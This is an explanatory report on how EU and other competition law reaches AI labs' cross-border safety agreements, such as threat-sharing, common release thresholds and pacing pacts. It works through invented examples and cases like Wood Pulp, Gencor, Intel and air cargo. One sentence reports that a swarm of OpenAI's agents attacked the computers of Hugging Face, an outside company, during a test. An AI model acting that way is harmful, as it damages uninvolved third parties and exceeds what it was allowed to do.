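# How foreign competition law reaches AI safety agreements across borders

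## What is a cross-border AI safety agreement, and what does it mean for competition law to reach it?

In a cross-border AI safety agreement, companies that develop advanced AI models promise one another to take certain precautions, and the companies or their customers are in more than one country. People in the field call these companies labs and their most capable systems frontier models. The promises range from passing on a warning about a security flaw to slowing the development of new models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to many of the same customers, so a safety promise between them is also an agreement between competitors. Such agreements are a central concern of competition law (antitrust law, in American usage), which forbids rivals to cooperate in ways that harm competition.

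Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. The UK has a close counterpart, the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and in China the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces the Anti-Monopoly Law. All four laws can apply to agreements signed abroad, so a pact among American labs may fall under several of them at once, and the authorities that enforce them may reach different conclusions about it.

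### What the labs have agreed so far

The broadest set of common promises dates from the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* counted 16 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Middle East, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the British announcement, they also promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model that exceeds them.

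The Seoul commitments involve little coordination between competitors. Each lab writes its own thresholds and judges its own models against them, so a lawyer could describe the commitments as separate promises to two governments. Calling them "voluntary" is a weaker defence than it sounds, because both EU and US law can treat an informal understanding between rivals as an agreement even if nobody could enforce it in court.

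Some of the labs also cooperate through a standing body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Three of the founders now want a stronger body, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, its planned work includes setting rules for reporting incidents, supporting outside testing before release and accrediting auditors. The same report mentions a fear that the body could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open-source models, who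 might have little say in its standards.

The most ambitious proposal comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which appeared on 12 September, is an argument for improving AI models more slowly so that work on their safety can keep up. He proposes three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, close to what an employee has.
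2. Labs in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

A lab can admit evaluators without asking a rival, and Anthropic committed to doing so at once. Coordination between labs is more legally delicate, and Amodei suggests that governments mediate it or waive antitrust restrictions. The law firm Holland & Knight gives examples of what the labs might agree on. One is a checkpoint at which a model that could, for example, break into software unaided at a certain success rate would need specified safety certifications before its developer went further. The labs might also limit the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

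Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now owns the lab xAI, backed the essay on the day it appeared. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed soon after, as Alberto recounts in his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. An opinion piece in The New Indian Express points out that none of the three named a rate. That made the endorsements easy to give, but it also left them some way short of an agreement in the legal sense, because praising a rival's essay doesn't commit anyone to a particular rate.

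Most of what has happened since needs no pact. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI has signed up four embedded evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It did so partly to meet its commitments under a voluntary White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists as signatories the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing,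 give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported a complaint from the French group CeSIA that the text is too weak.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), is mainly about legislation. It proposes a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI systems, and pacing in general. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the speed limit would make a lab wait about 60 to 90 days before using a markedly more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait of its own and has moved the start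 of its next large training run from November to January. A lab that waits because a statute requires it, or because its own managers decided to, has not made an agreement with a competitor.

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared industry standards that would require labs to show adequate safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that OpenAI complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI will now publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although it regards the figures as commercially sensitive. Competition authorities tend to scrutinize rivals that share such information, even publicly. By early December 2026, no group of labs had announced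 an agreement on the pace of development.

### Three running examples and a summit variant

The real agreements are too vague to test legal rules on, so this report uses three invented ones throughout. In each, four American labs sign the agreement in California. All four sell access to their models in the EU and the UK through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. None officially sells in China.

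Under the threat-sharing agreement, the labs exchange technical information on incidents, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. They do not discuss prices, customers or release dates, and each still decides for itself what to build and sell.

Under the common-threshold agreement, the labs promise not to release a model in any country if it fails a shared safety test. Each lab may still train any model it wants, and may release a model that passes whenever it chooses and at its own price.

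Under the pacing agreement, the labs limit how fast they train or develop more capable models. They might cap the computing power for a training run, or wait a set number of days before letting a new model help build its successor. Such limits are very hard to confine to one country because a model that nobody has trained is unavailable in every market, whereas a lab can keep a finished model out of Europe and still sell it in America.

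In the summit variant, a French lab and a Chinese lab join the other four, and all six sign at an international summit. The closest recent parallel is the Paris Call, whose signatories include Mistral AI, OpenAI and Anthropic but no Chinese company. The Chinese lab Zhipu did sign in Seoul.

### Why a promise about safety can restrict competition

Competition law protects more than low prices. Customers also benefit when rivals compete on quantity, quality and speed, and an agreement to hold back on any of these can harm them much as a price cartel does. Article 101 covers agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission, which enforces the article for the EU, applied the part about technical development to carmakers, fining Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on emission-cleaning technology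 for diesel cars. The companies could clean exhaust gases better than the law required, but they had avoided competing to do so.

The pacing agreement is the most exposed of the three to competition law. Holland & Knight thinks a court could see it as a restriction of output, meaning an agreement among competitors to limit the quantity, quality or pace of what they produce. American courts condemn a "naked" restriction, one whose only purpose is to suppress competition, without examining its actual effects. If a restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, they weigh its benefits against its harms. A good motive does not determine which treatment an agreement receives. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, and the Supreme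 Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

Amodei argues that if labs slowed down together, they could do the necessary safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. This appeals to a lab that wants to be careful, because slowing down alone puts it at a disadvantage (OpenAI says its pause in September did real harm to its competitive position). To a competition lawyer, however, such a pact sounds like an agreement to remove the penalty that rivals normally impose on slower companies.

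However, if the market does not reward safety toward outsiders, competition may supply too little of it, and a common rule might leave the public better off. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test they were running. The New Indian Express piece observes that customers' choices do not put a price on this kind of harm. Whether a competition law allows this argument depends on its substantive rules, which vary from one law to another.

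The common-threshold agreement raises a milder competition concern. It can delay a product or keep it off the market, and a badly designed test could shut out smaller developers, but technical standards often keep unsafe goods from sale and are still lawful. The terms of the threat-sharing agreement do not restrict anything, but the warnings can raise a concern because a lab that reports a dangerous capability in an unreleased model also tells its rivals how far along that model is.

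### Reach, illegality and enforcement

When people ask whether a safety pact "violates antitrust law", they are usually asking three questions that can have different answers: whether a particular country's law applies to the pact, whether the pact is unlawful under that law, and whether that country's competition authority can act against the companies that signed it.

Suppose the European Commission looks into the threat-sharing agreement. It might conclude that Article 101 applies because the labs compete for European customers, but that exchanging vulnerability reports doesn't restrict competition. The agreement would then be within the law's reach but legal, like many joint standards and research projects. Being within reach means only that an authority may examine whether the agreement restricts competition. Conversely, a blatant cartel may be outside a country's law because it has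 no connection to that country's markets.

The first of these matters is jurisdiction to prescribe, a state's power to apply its rules to some conduct. States generally base it on territory, nationality or effects. Territory is the oldest and least disputed ground, and covers what people do inside the state's borders. Nationality covers what the state's own citizens and companies do, even abroad. The effects ground covers conduct abroad, even by foreign companies, that harms the state's own market, for example by raising a price or delaying a product. It is the most contested ground, because a pact among large companies has some effect almost everywhere. Legal systems limit it by requiring the effect to be, for example, direct, foreseeable or substantial.

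Enforcement follows stricter rules, as the *Lotus* case shows. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after he came ashore in Constantinople. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Turkey had broken no rule of international law, since the effects of the offence fell on a Turkish vessel. The court also said that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission. Turkey could try the officer because he was in Constantinople, but it could not have sent police to Marseille to arrest him. A foreign competition authority that wants to fine a lab in San Francisco faces a similar problem.

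Applied to the running examples, the grounds give each legal system a different starting point.

| Legal system | Links to the four-lab version | What the summit variant adds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | American companies, signing at home and selling at home | Two foreign labs, whose links depend on their American business |
| European Union | API sales to customers in the EU | A French lab, with decisions and development work on EU territory |
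| United Kingdom | API sales to customers in the UK | Little, unless the summit takes place there |
| China | No official sales, so at most indirect effects | A Chinese lab, with its work and customers in China |

API sales are harder to classify than their entries suggest. When a company in Lyon pays for answers from a model that runs on servers in Virginia, the lab could be seen as doing business in France, or as acting in America with effects in France. The authority can rely on territory alone under the first view but must prove effects under the second.

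## Does EU law apply to an agreement that is signed elsewhere but carried out in Europe?

An agreement that labs sign in California can fall under Article 101 if they carry it out by selling to customers in the EU, even without a European office or subsidiary. This rule, called the implementation doctrine, treats the European part of a foreign agreement as conduct on EU territory, so the European Commission can rely on the least disputed ground of jurisdiction. The doctrine suits agreements about what companies sell, but it is harder to apply to a pacing agreement, which is largely a promise not to do something.

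### Dyestuffs: reaching a parent through its subsidiaries

The EU's highest court first dealt with this question in the Dyestuffs case. Dye makers had raised prices in 1964, 1965 and 1967, and the Commission fined several of them, including Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), for acting together. ICI, a British company, replied that the Commission had no power over it. Britain did not join the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, until 1973. According to Quimbee's *Imperial Chemical Industries Ltd. v. Commission (Dyestuffs)*, a case summary for law students, the Commission argued that ICI had told its European subsidiaries to raise prices and formed one economic unit with them.

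The European Court of Justice accepted this argument in *Imperial Chemical Industries Limited v. Commission of the European Communities* (1972). EU competition law applies to economic units, and one unit may contain several legally separate companies. A subsidiary that follows its parent's instructions on prices is not acting independently, so the Court attributed its conduct to the parent. ICI had therefore acted inside the Community through its subsidiaries. An Advocate General, who publishes independent advice before the judges decide, had recommended a test based on effects, but the Court did not need one.

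The same reasoning would apply to an American lab that sells its models in Europe through an Irish subsidiary. If head office tells the subsidiary to withhold a model that failed a shared safety test, the subsidiary's compliance counts as the parent's own conduct. But under Dyestuffs alone, a company could avoid EU competition law by closing its European subsidiary and selling from abroad.

### Wood Pulp: forming an agreement and implementing it

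The companies in the Wood Pulp case had a looser connection to Europe. The producers that appealed had their registered offices in Finland, Canada and the United States. In 1984 the Commission found that producers had coordinated both the prices they announced to European customers each quarter and the prices they charged. Some sold through European branches, subsidiaries or agents, and others exported directly to customers. By the Commission's count, the coordination affected two-thirds of shipments of the product to the Community and 60% of consumption there.

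The Commission had justified its jurisdiction partly by the substantial and intended effect on European prices. The producers objected that international law did not allow it to regulate foreign conduct merely because of its economic repercussions. (The American producers also relied, without success, on an exemption for export cartels in US law.) The Court decided to rule on jurisdiction before considering whether anyone had colluded. The reasoning of the European Court of Justice in *Ahlström v Commission* (1988) has four steps:

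1. Foreign producers that sell directly to buyers in the Community, and compete on price for their orders, are competing within the common market.
2. An unlawful agreement has two elements, its formation and its implementation. If the place of formation decided which law applied, companies could escape the law by meeting somewhere else, so the place of implementation is decisive.
3. The producers implemented their agreement in the Community by selling there at coordinated prices. It made no difference whether they used subsidiaries, agents or branches to deal with their customers.
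4. Because the implementation took place in the Community, the principle of territoriality justified the Commission's jurisdiction.

Because of the fourth step, the Court did not have to adopt an effects test. The producers had challenged jurisdiction based on effects alone, but the Court found conduct on Community territory. Its Advocate General, Marco Darmon, had proposed checking whether the effects were substantial, direct and foreseeable. Under the Court's approach, the Commission can establish jurisdiction without that inquiry if it can show that the agreement was implemented in the Community. Gubner (1990), in *Wood Pulp*, nevertheless discussed the ruling under the heading of effects jurisdiction, which he called the Community's "new weapon".

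The Court of Justice annulled the decision against one party, an export association to which some of the American producers belonged. The association recommended prices to its members but made and sold nothing itself, and the Court found that it had played no separate role in implementing the pricing agreements. A body like the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might be treated the same way if it only wrote a safety test and left the labs to apply it. But it could not count on this, because in 2015 the Court upheld fines on a Swiss consultancy that had organised cartel meetings without selling the products concerned. The labs themselves would gain no protection from making their agreement through an association.

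When the Wood Pulp case returned to the European Court of Justice on its merits, the Court annulled most of the findings of infringement in *A Ahlstrom Osakeyhtio and others v Commission* (1993). The judges had asked economists to study the market, and concluded that collusion was not the only plausible explanation for the producers' parallel price announcements. Wood Pulp is a precedent on the reach of EU law, but the Commission failed to prove most of what it alleged in the case.

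### Trade between member states

Article 101 applies only to agreements that may affect trade between member states. This condition separates EU competition law from national competition law, which can still cover an agreement of purely local importance. The condition does not decide whether the EU has jurisdiction over a foreign company. The General Court, the first court to hear challenges to the Commission's decisions, has treated that as a separate question.

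The condition is easy to meet. The Court of Justice explained in 1993 that it must be possible to foresee, with sufficient probability, that the agreement may influence the pattern of trade in a way that could hinder the single market. The influence can be indirect or only potential. An agreement to fix the price of a raw material may qualify even if nobody trades the material between member states, so long as companies use it in another product that they market elsewhere in the Community.

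AI models are often ingredients of this kind. A Dutch company might build accounting software on an American lab's model and sell the software in Germany and Spain. If the labs agree to withhold a better model, they may change the trade in accounting software between EU countries, even though the Dutch company gets its model directly from California.

The influence on trade must also be more than insignificant. In its 2004 guidelines, the Commission presumes that an agreement between competitors falls below this level if together they have no more than 5% of any affected EU market and their EU sales of the products total no more than €40 million a year. Four leading American labs that sell throughout the EU would almost certainly exceed both figures.

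### Which of the running examples do the labs implement in Europe?

API sales fit the Wood Pulp reasoning well. The Court relied on direct sales to European buyers. A company in Lyon that pays for answers from a server in Virginia is a buyer in the EU, and the labs compete for its business. A lab's lawyers could point out that wood pulp physically entered Europe, whereas the model stays in America, but it would be odd if a lab could avoid the rule by its choice of data centre.

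When a lab offers European customers a model that has passed the shared test, it is probably implementing the common-threshold agreement in Europe. The agreed term concerns safety rather than price, but it still determines what the labs may sell. If a lab would have released the same model without the agreement, that might help to show that the agreement did little harm to competition, but it would not change where the labs carried it out.

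The position is less clear when a model reaches Europe inside somebody else's product, for example when an American software company builds a lab's model into a program and sells it in Germany. The Commission faced a similar difficulty with a cartel of LCD panel makers, because some of the panels went into finished goods outside Europe before reaching European customers. *What Sales to Take Into Account When Calculating EU Cartel Fines*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, reports that Advocate General Melchior Wathelet thought the Commission had exceeded its territorial powers by counting sales of such goods. Another Advocate General, Nils Wahl, later took the more flexible view that indirect sales could amount to implementation, depending, for example, on the corporate links between the makers of the component and the finished product. The Court decided the LCD case without settling this point.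 It would matter most for a lab with no direct customers in Europe, but all four labs in the running examples have them.

The threat-sharing agreement has a weaker connection to Europe. The labs might send and read their warnings entirely in California, and the agreement does not govern what they sell. If a lab fixes a flaw after receiving a warning, its European customers get a safer model, but the fix does not carry out any promise to its rivals. One of the Commission's findings in Wood Pulp concerned an exchange of price data through a centre run by a Swiss trust company, but the Court's reasoning on jurisdiction was about sales at coordinated prices. The Commission would have a much stronger argument if the labs used the warnings to coordinate their releases in Europe.

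### Can a promise not to act be implemented in Europe?

A pacing agreement could leave the Commission without any conduct in Europe to point to. Its immediate result might be that a lab does not start a training run at a data centre in Texas. The labs would argue that holding off on a run in Texas does not count as implementing the agreement in the EU.

They would find some support in Wahl's 2016 opinion in a case about the chipmaker Intel. He wrote that implementing something means carrying it out or putting it into effect, so an essential part of the unlawful conduct must take place in the EU. He warned that if this were the only basis for jurisdiction, EU law could miss omissions such as boycotts and refusals to deal, so he also accepted an effects test. Steptoe describes the same gap, using the example of companies that agree to divide the world into territories. A company that stays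 out of Europe under such an agreement makes no sales there, and several Advocates General have suggested basing jurisdiction on effects in these cases.

Treating a product's absence as implementation would also be a problem, because companies that jointly abandoned a project would then be implementing their decision in every country. The doctrine would reach as far as an effects test, but the Commission would not have to show that the effects were foreseeable or substantial.

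On the other side, the Court wanted to prevent companies from escaping the law by making their agreements abroad. It would be strange if the law stopped foreign producers from agreeing to raise prices for Europeans but let them agree to restrict sales to them. Article 101 expressly mentions limits on production and technical development, and the Commission has long treated such limits as part of a cartel. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 13 July 1994* (1994) condemned cartonboard makers for controlling supply, among other practices. But those producers were supplying the Community at the time, so the Commission could point to ordinary sales as well as to the missing output.

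The EU courts have also upheld action against companies that refused to sell. In the early 1970s an American company, Commercial Solvents, and its Italian subsidiary stopped supplying a drug maker called Zoja with a chemical it needed. The American parent objected that it did no business in the Community. The European Court of Justice (1974) treated parent and subsidiary as one economic unit in their dealings with Zoja and upheld the finding that they had abused a dominant position. In 2016 the Court upheld a fine on Toshiba for its part in an understanding that Japanese makers of power transformers would not sell in Europe and European makers would not sell in Japan. Neither case settles the problem of the pacing agreement, because Commercial Solvents had a subsidiary in Italy, and the Toshiba judgment was about whether an understanding with European companies restricted competition.

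The General Court came closest to deciding this question in the Intel case. Intel had paid computer makers to delay laptops that contained a rival's chips. In 2014 the General Court held that a computer maker implemented this restriction in Europe by not selling the laptops there. Advocate General Wahl found the reasoning unconvincing, because the Commission had accused only Intel, and the conduct in Europe was by Intel's customers. But he accepted that either side's conduct could have counted if the Commission had treated the arrangement as an unlawful agreement between them, as it would treat a pact between labs. The Court of Justice later upheld the Commission's jurisdiction based on the conduct's effects in Europe.

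If the General Court was right, EU law applies to the common-threshold agreement even when a model fails the test. Much like a computer maker holding back a laptop, the lab is withholding a finished product that it could offer to European customers, because it promised its rivals that it would.

A cap on training is further removed from the European market because there is no finished model to withhold. The Commission could argue that the labs implement the cap whenever they sell Europeans an older model in place of the one they agreed not to build. This argument has some force, since any limit on output determines what remains on sale. But each lab may set its own terms for selling its older models, whereas the wood pulp producers sold at the prices they had agreed. Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer at Geradin Partners, notes that coordination on the pace of AI development could raise a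 problem under Article 101 if it restricts innovation. That harm can arise long before there is anything to sell, when the implementation doctrine is weakest.

The summit variant gives the Commission a better argument. If the French lab leaves computers in France idle to comply with the cap, the Commission could argue that all six labs made an agreement that one of them is implementing in the EU. Wahl thought it enough for an essential part of the conduct to take place there. If the pact included only the four American labs, and the training run they held off starting was in Texas, the Commission would do better to rely on the pact's effects in Europe.

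## Does EU law apply when only the effects are felt in Europe?

Under the qualified effects test, Article 101 can apply to an agreement that nobody carries out in Europe if it was foreseeable that the agreement would have an immediate and substantial effect there. A lower EU court adopted the test in a merger case in 1999, and the EU's highest court endorsed it in 2017. In its February 2026 air cargo judgments, the highest court confirmed that the European Commission may rely on this test alone. The Commission would therefore not have to find any conduct in Europe to apply Article 101 to a pacing agreement. Its main difficulty would be showing that the effect is immediate, since a training run that never starts may not affect customers for a year or more.

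### Gencor: a merger of South African mines

In 1995 the South African company Gencor and the British company Lonrho agreed to combine their platinum businesses in South Africa. The South African competition authority had no objection. The companies also had to notify the Commission, because EU merger rules cover companies with large enough sales in Europe, wherever they mine or manufacture. The Commission prohibited the merger in 1996 because it expected the merged business and the market leader, Amplats, to jointly dominate the world markets for platinum and rhodium.

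Gencor challenged the prohibition and lost. The three criteria in EU case law come from *Gencor Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1999), decided by the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court. The court first found that the merger rules covered the deal. It then held that international law allowed the Community to apply those rules to mines in South Africa if an immediate and substantial effect in the Community was foreseeable.

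Gencor argued that the effect would not be substantial, because western Europe accounted for only about a fifth of world demand, while Japan bought about half. The court thought a fifth was enough. It also counted the European sales of Amplats, which would have been the other member of the duopoly, raising the combined share of the European market to as much as 65%. The Community could act even though the merger would also affect other parts of the world.

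The dispute over immediacy is more relevant to AI. The Commission had predicted that the duopoly would emerge only in the "medium term", once Russia had run down its stocks of the metals. Gencor argued that any harm would also depend on the companies' later conduct. The court replied that the merger would immediately and lastingly change the structure of the market, creating conditions in which abuses were possible and made economic sense, even if the companies committed none until later.

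### Intel and the computers made in China

Merger control always involves prediction, so Gencor did not settle whether the same test applied to agreements and abuses. That question reached the EU's highest court in the Intel case. In 2009 the Commission had fined Intel €1.06 billion for trying to shut out AMD, its rival in computer processors. Part of the case concerned Intel's 2006 and 2007 agreements with Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker. Intel paid Lenovo to delay laptops with AMD chips and gave it rebates for buying all or almost all of its processors from Intel. Intel made and sold the processors outside Europe, and Lenovo built them into computers in China, as Inside Global Tech's *The European Court of Justice's judgment in Intel* (2017) explains.

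Intel argued that the Commission could rely only on the implementation doctrine. It also argued that, even if effects counted, these deals affected so few products that their effect in Europe was negligible. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both arguments in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2017). It reasoned that the implementation and effects tests both aim to catch conduct outside the EU that is liable to harm competition inside it. Competition Bulletin (2017) notes that this was the first time the EU's highest court had recognised the effects test.

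The Court then agreed with the General Court that probable effects are enough to satisfy the foreseeability criterion. This fits the test's wording, which concerns what companies could expect when they acted. If the Commission had to prove actual harm, it could do nothing about a plan that failed or that it discovered early.

The evidence about Europe was thin. Lenovo had postponed the worldwide launch of certain models, which its records showed it had planned to sell in a region called Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Intel suggested at the hearing that all of these computers might have gone to the Middle East or Africa, but the judges dismissed this as speculation because Intel offered nothing to support it. Europe was a very important part of the region, so the sales plans showed at least a potential effect there. A lab whose internal plan gives a European release date for a new model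 would struggle to argue that a delay had no effect in Europe.

The Court looked at Intel's conduct as a whole to decide whether the effect was immediate and substantial. The Lenovo deals were part of a strategy to keep AMD out of the most important sales channels, and Intel no longer disputed this by the time of the appeal. Assessing each deal separately would have split the strategy artificially, and parts of it might have escaped EU law. Advocate General Wahl had taken a stricter view. According to the National Law Review, he accepted that the Lenovo agreements might have had qualified effects but thought the General Court had not adequately shown that they did.

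The later judgments in the Intel case concerned rebates and left the 2017 ruling on jurisdiction in place. In 2017 the Court of Justice had also sent the case back because the General Court had not examined all of Intel's arguments on whether its rebates could exclude an equally efficient competitor. In 2022 the General Court annulled the findings about the rebates, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in 2024. JD Supra's *Intel v. Commission* describes the 2022 ruling as a landmark on what the Commission must prove about rebates. The EU courts applied the same jurisdiction test in the air cargo cases.

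### Air cargo: flights that began outside Europe

Between 1999 and 2006 a group of airlines coordinated the fuel and security surcharges they added to freight prices. They also refused to pay commission on the surcharges to freight forwarders, the intermediaries who book cargo space for exporters. The Commission fined them about €790 million in 2010. The General Court annulled that decision because its reasoning contradicted itself, and in 2017 the Commission adopted a new one, with fines of €776 million.

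The airlines' main objection to the Commission's jurisdiction concerned inbound freight, meaning cargo they flew to Europe from elsewhere. According to Macfarlanes' *Final boarding call*, they argued that almost all sales of these services took place outside the European Economic Area, or EEA (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), so they had not implemented the cartel there. In their view, the effects test showed only that international law permitted the Commission to act, and EU law also required implementation.

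In March 2022 the General Court upheld the Commission's jurisdiction over inbound freight on the basis of effects alone. It reduced some airlines' fines, but for reasons unrelated to jurisdiction. According to Agence Europe's *Airfreight cartel EU General Court upholds fines against five airlines*, some had not taken part in every element of the cartel, and others had not taken part on certain routes.

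The appeals ended on 26 February 2026 with 13 judgments. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Airfreight cartel* (2026) reports that 12 airlines lost, while SAS won a lower fine because of errors in the calculation. On jurisdiction, the Court held that satisfying either the implementation test or the effects test is enough. Labs can therefore no longer avoid Article 101 by showing that they did not implement their agreement in Europe, an argument that had some force after Intel.

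The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest February 2026* (2026) summarizes the judgments, including two further points that bear on AI agreements. When the Commission sends companies its formal accusations, it does not have to name the jurisdictional test it will rely on, as long as it sets out the essential facts. And Air Canada was liable for the cartel's conduct on routes within Europe that it did not fly, because it had knowingly contributed to the common plan. In the summit variant, a Chinese lab with no European customers might therefore share liability for a pact that slowed the release of models in Europe.

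### The three criteria

An effect is foreseeable if the companies should have anticipated it from practical experience, even if they did not want it. A loss that results only from "an entirely extraordinary train of events" is not foreseeable. The Court regarded higher import prices as a foreseeable result of coordinated surcharges, and the General Court did not have to check whether forwarders and exporters had passed the surcharges on.

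For an effect to be immediate, the agreement must be liable to affect competition in the EU without depending on an unrelated decision or event. The airlines pointed out that their surcharges could reach European buyers only through the decisions of forwarders and exporters. The effect was still immediate, because those decisions were an objective result of the cartel in a normally functioning market. None of the judgments sets a time limit within which the effect must occur.

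An effect is substantial if it is large enough to matter to competition in the EU. The courts have not set a minimum percentage. They have looked at the companies' share of European sales and at how much of the market the conduct affects. Since the Intel judgment, they may also consider the conduct as a whole.

The three running examples fare differently under these criteria.

| Agreement | Foreseeable? | Immediate? | Substantial? |
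|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-sharing | Only if the warnings are likely to change what labs sell or when | If a lab changes its commercial plans in response | Unlikely |
| Common-threshold | Yes, if the labs expect some models to fail the test | Yes, from the date when the model would have gone on sale | Yes for a leading model, less clear for a minor one |
| Pacing | Yes, because the labs promise to go more slowly | Disputed | Probably, given the labs' share of sales |

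The effects test concerns harm to competition. The threat-sharing agreement gives European customers safer models, and repairing a security flaw does not harm competition. To meet the test, the Commission would have to argue that a lab might compete less hard after learning from a warning that a rival's next model has problems. The Commission therefore has to form a view of the harm before it knows whether EU law applies.

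When the labs sign the common-threshold agreement, perhaps nobody knows which model will fail the test, or whether any will. But a test that every model was certain to pass would be pointless, so labs that adopt one should expect it to keep some models from European customers, at least for a while, and a probable effect is enough.

### A six-month delay in numbers

Suppose customers in the EU spend €5 billion a year on access to advanced AI models, and the four labs make 80% of those sales, or €4 billion. (These figures are invented.) Each lab has a new model ready for release on 1 March. All four models fail the shared safety test, and the labs need until 1 September to fix them.

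During those six months, the labs sell Europeans €2 billion of access to older models. If half of that spending would have gone to the new models, the delay affects €1 billion of purchases. If the new models would have given customers 10% more value for the same money, the delay costs them about €100 million.

All three criteria look easy to satisfy here. The labs' own release plans make the effect foreseeable, and it is immediate because it begins on 1 March. It also looks substantial, because the agreement covers 80% of the market, more than the combined share that the judges considered in Gencor, and six months is a long time in an industry that replaces its leading models several times a year.

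Suppose that only one model fails, from a lab with 5% of EU sales, while the other three labs release theirs on time. That lab's sales over six months are €125 million, and many of its customers can switch to one of the new models. Taken alone, this delay may not be substantial. The Commission could answer, as it did in Intel, that the agreement must be assessed as a whole. The agreement binds labs with 80% of the market, and any of their future models might fail the test.

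In a third version, each lab's own safety policy would have kept its model off the market until September anyway. The agreement then caused none of the delay, and the labs would have a good argument that it had no effect in Europe, but they would need evidence from before they signed. The Commission could reply that the agreement makes later delays more likely, because a lab can change its own policy whenever it likes but has promised its rivals to keep to the common one.

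The calculation leaves out the harm that a dangerous model might have done between March and September. Avoiding that harm could be a strong reason to permit the agreement, but it would not show that the agreement did not affect competition in Europe.

### Is the effect of a training limit immediate?

Under a pacing agreement, much more time passes between the promise and its effect. Suppose a cap on computing power stops a lab from starting a training run in January 2027, and the resulting model would have gone on sale in March 2028. For those 14 months, European customers can buy the same products they could have bought without the agreement.

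The labs' best argument against immediacy is that the effect depended on too many uncertain events. The training run might have failed, the model might have been too expensive to sell, the lab might have judged it unsafe, or a competitor outside the agreement might have released something better. These events have causes of their own, whereas a freight forwarder that passes on a surcharge is reacting to the cartel in the ordinary way. The labs could add that if an effect 14 months away counts as immediate, the immediacy requirement adds nothing to foreseeability.

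The Commission could reply that competition changes on the day the labs sign. Each lab trains better models and keeps its current prices down partly because it fears that a rival will overtake it. An agreement to go slowly reduces that fear at once, including the fear of losing European customers. In Gencor the Commission expected the duopoly only in the medium term, but the judges still found an immediate effect because the merger would alter the conditions of competition straight away. Gencor and the air cargo judgments treat immediacy as depending largely on what causes the effect, and much less on how soon customers notice it.

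However, the merger in Gencor would have permanently removed a competitor, and the judgment relied on this lasting change in the market. A pacing agreement leaves four labs, each of which could withdraw and start training again. A cap with no end date is closer to Gencor than a single 60-day wait, whose effect on European customers might be indistinguishable from ordinary development delays. If the limit on the leading labs is lasting, the Commission has the stronger argument, but none of these judgments applied the test to a product that did not yet exist.

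### Does lost innovation count as an effect?

These cases involved familiar effects. The air cargo cartel raised prices, the Gencor merger threatened to raise them by restricting output, and Intel's strategy limited buyers' choice of computers. The main harm from a pacing agreement would instead be that better models arrive later or never.

The test covers any effect on competition in the EU, not only effects on prices, and Article 101 expressly covers limits on technical development. The Lenovo deals had a similar effect, since postponing a launch meant that customers in Europe could not buy a product. Huijts also mentions harm to competing entrants, which would be easier to observe than lost innovation. For example, if a pact included a safety certificate that only large labs could afford, a smaller developer in Europe could show what it had lost.

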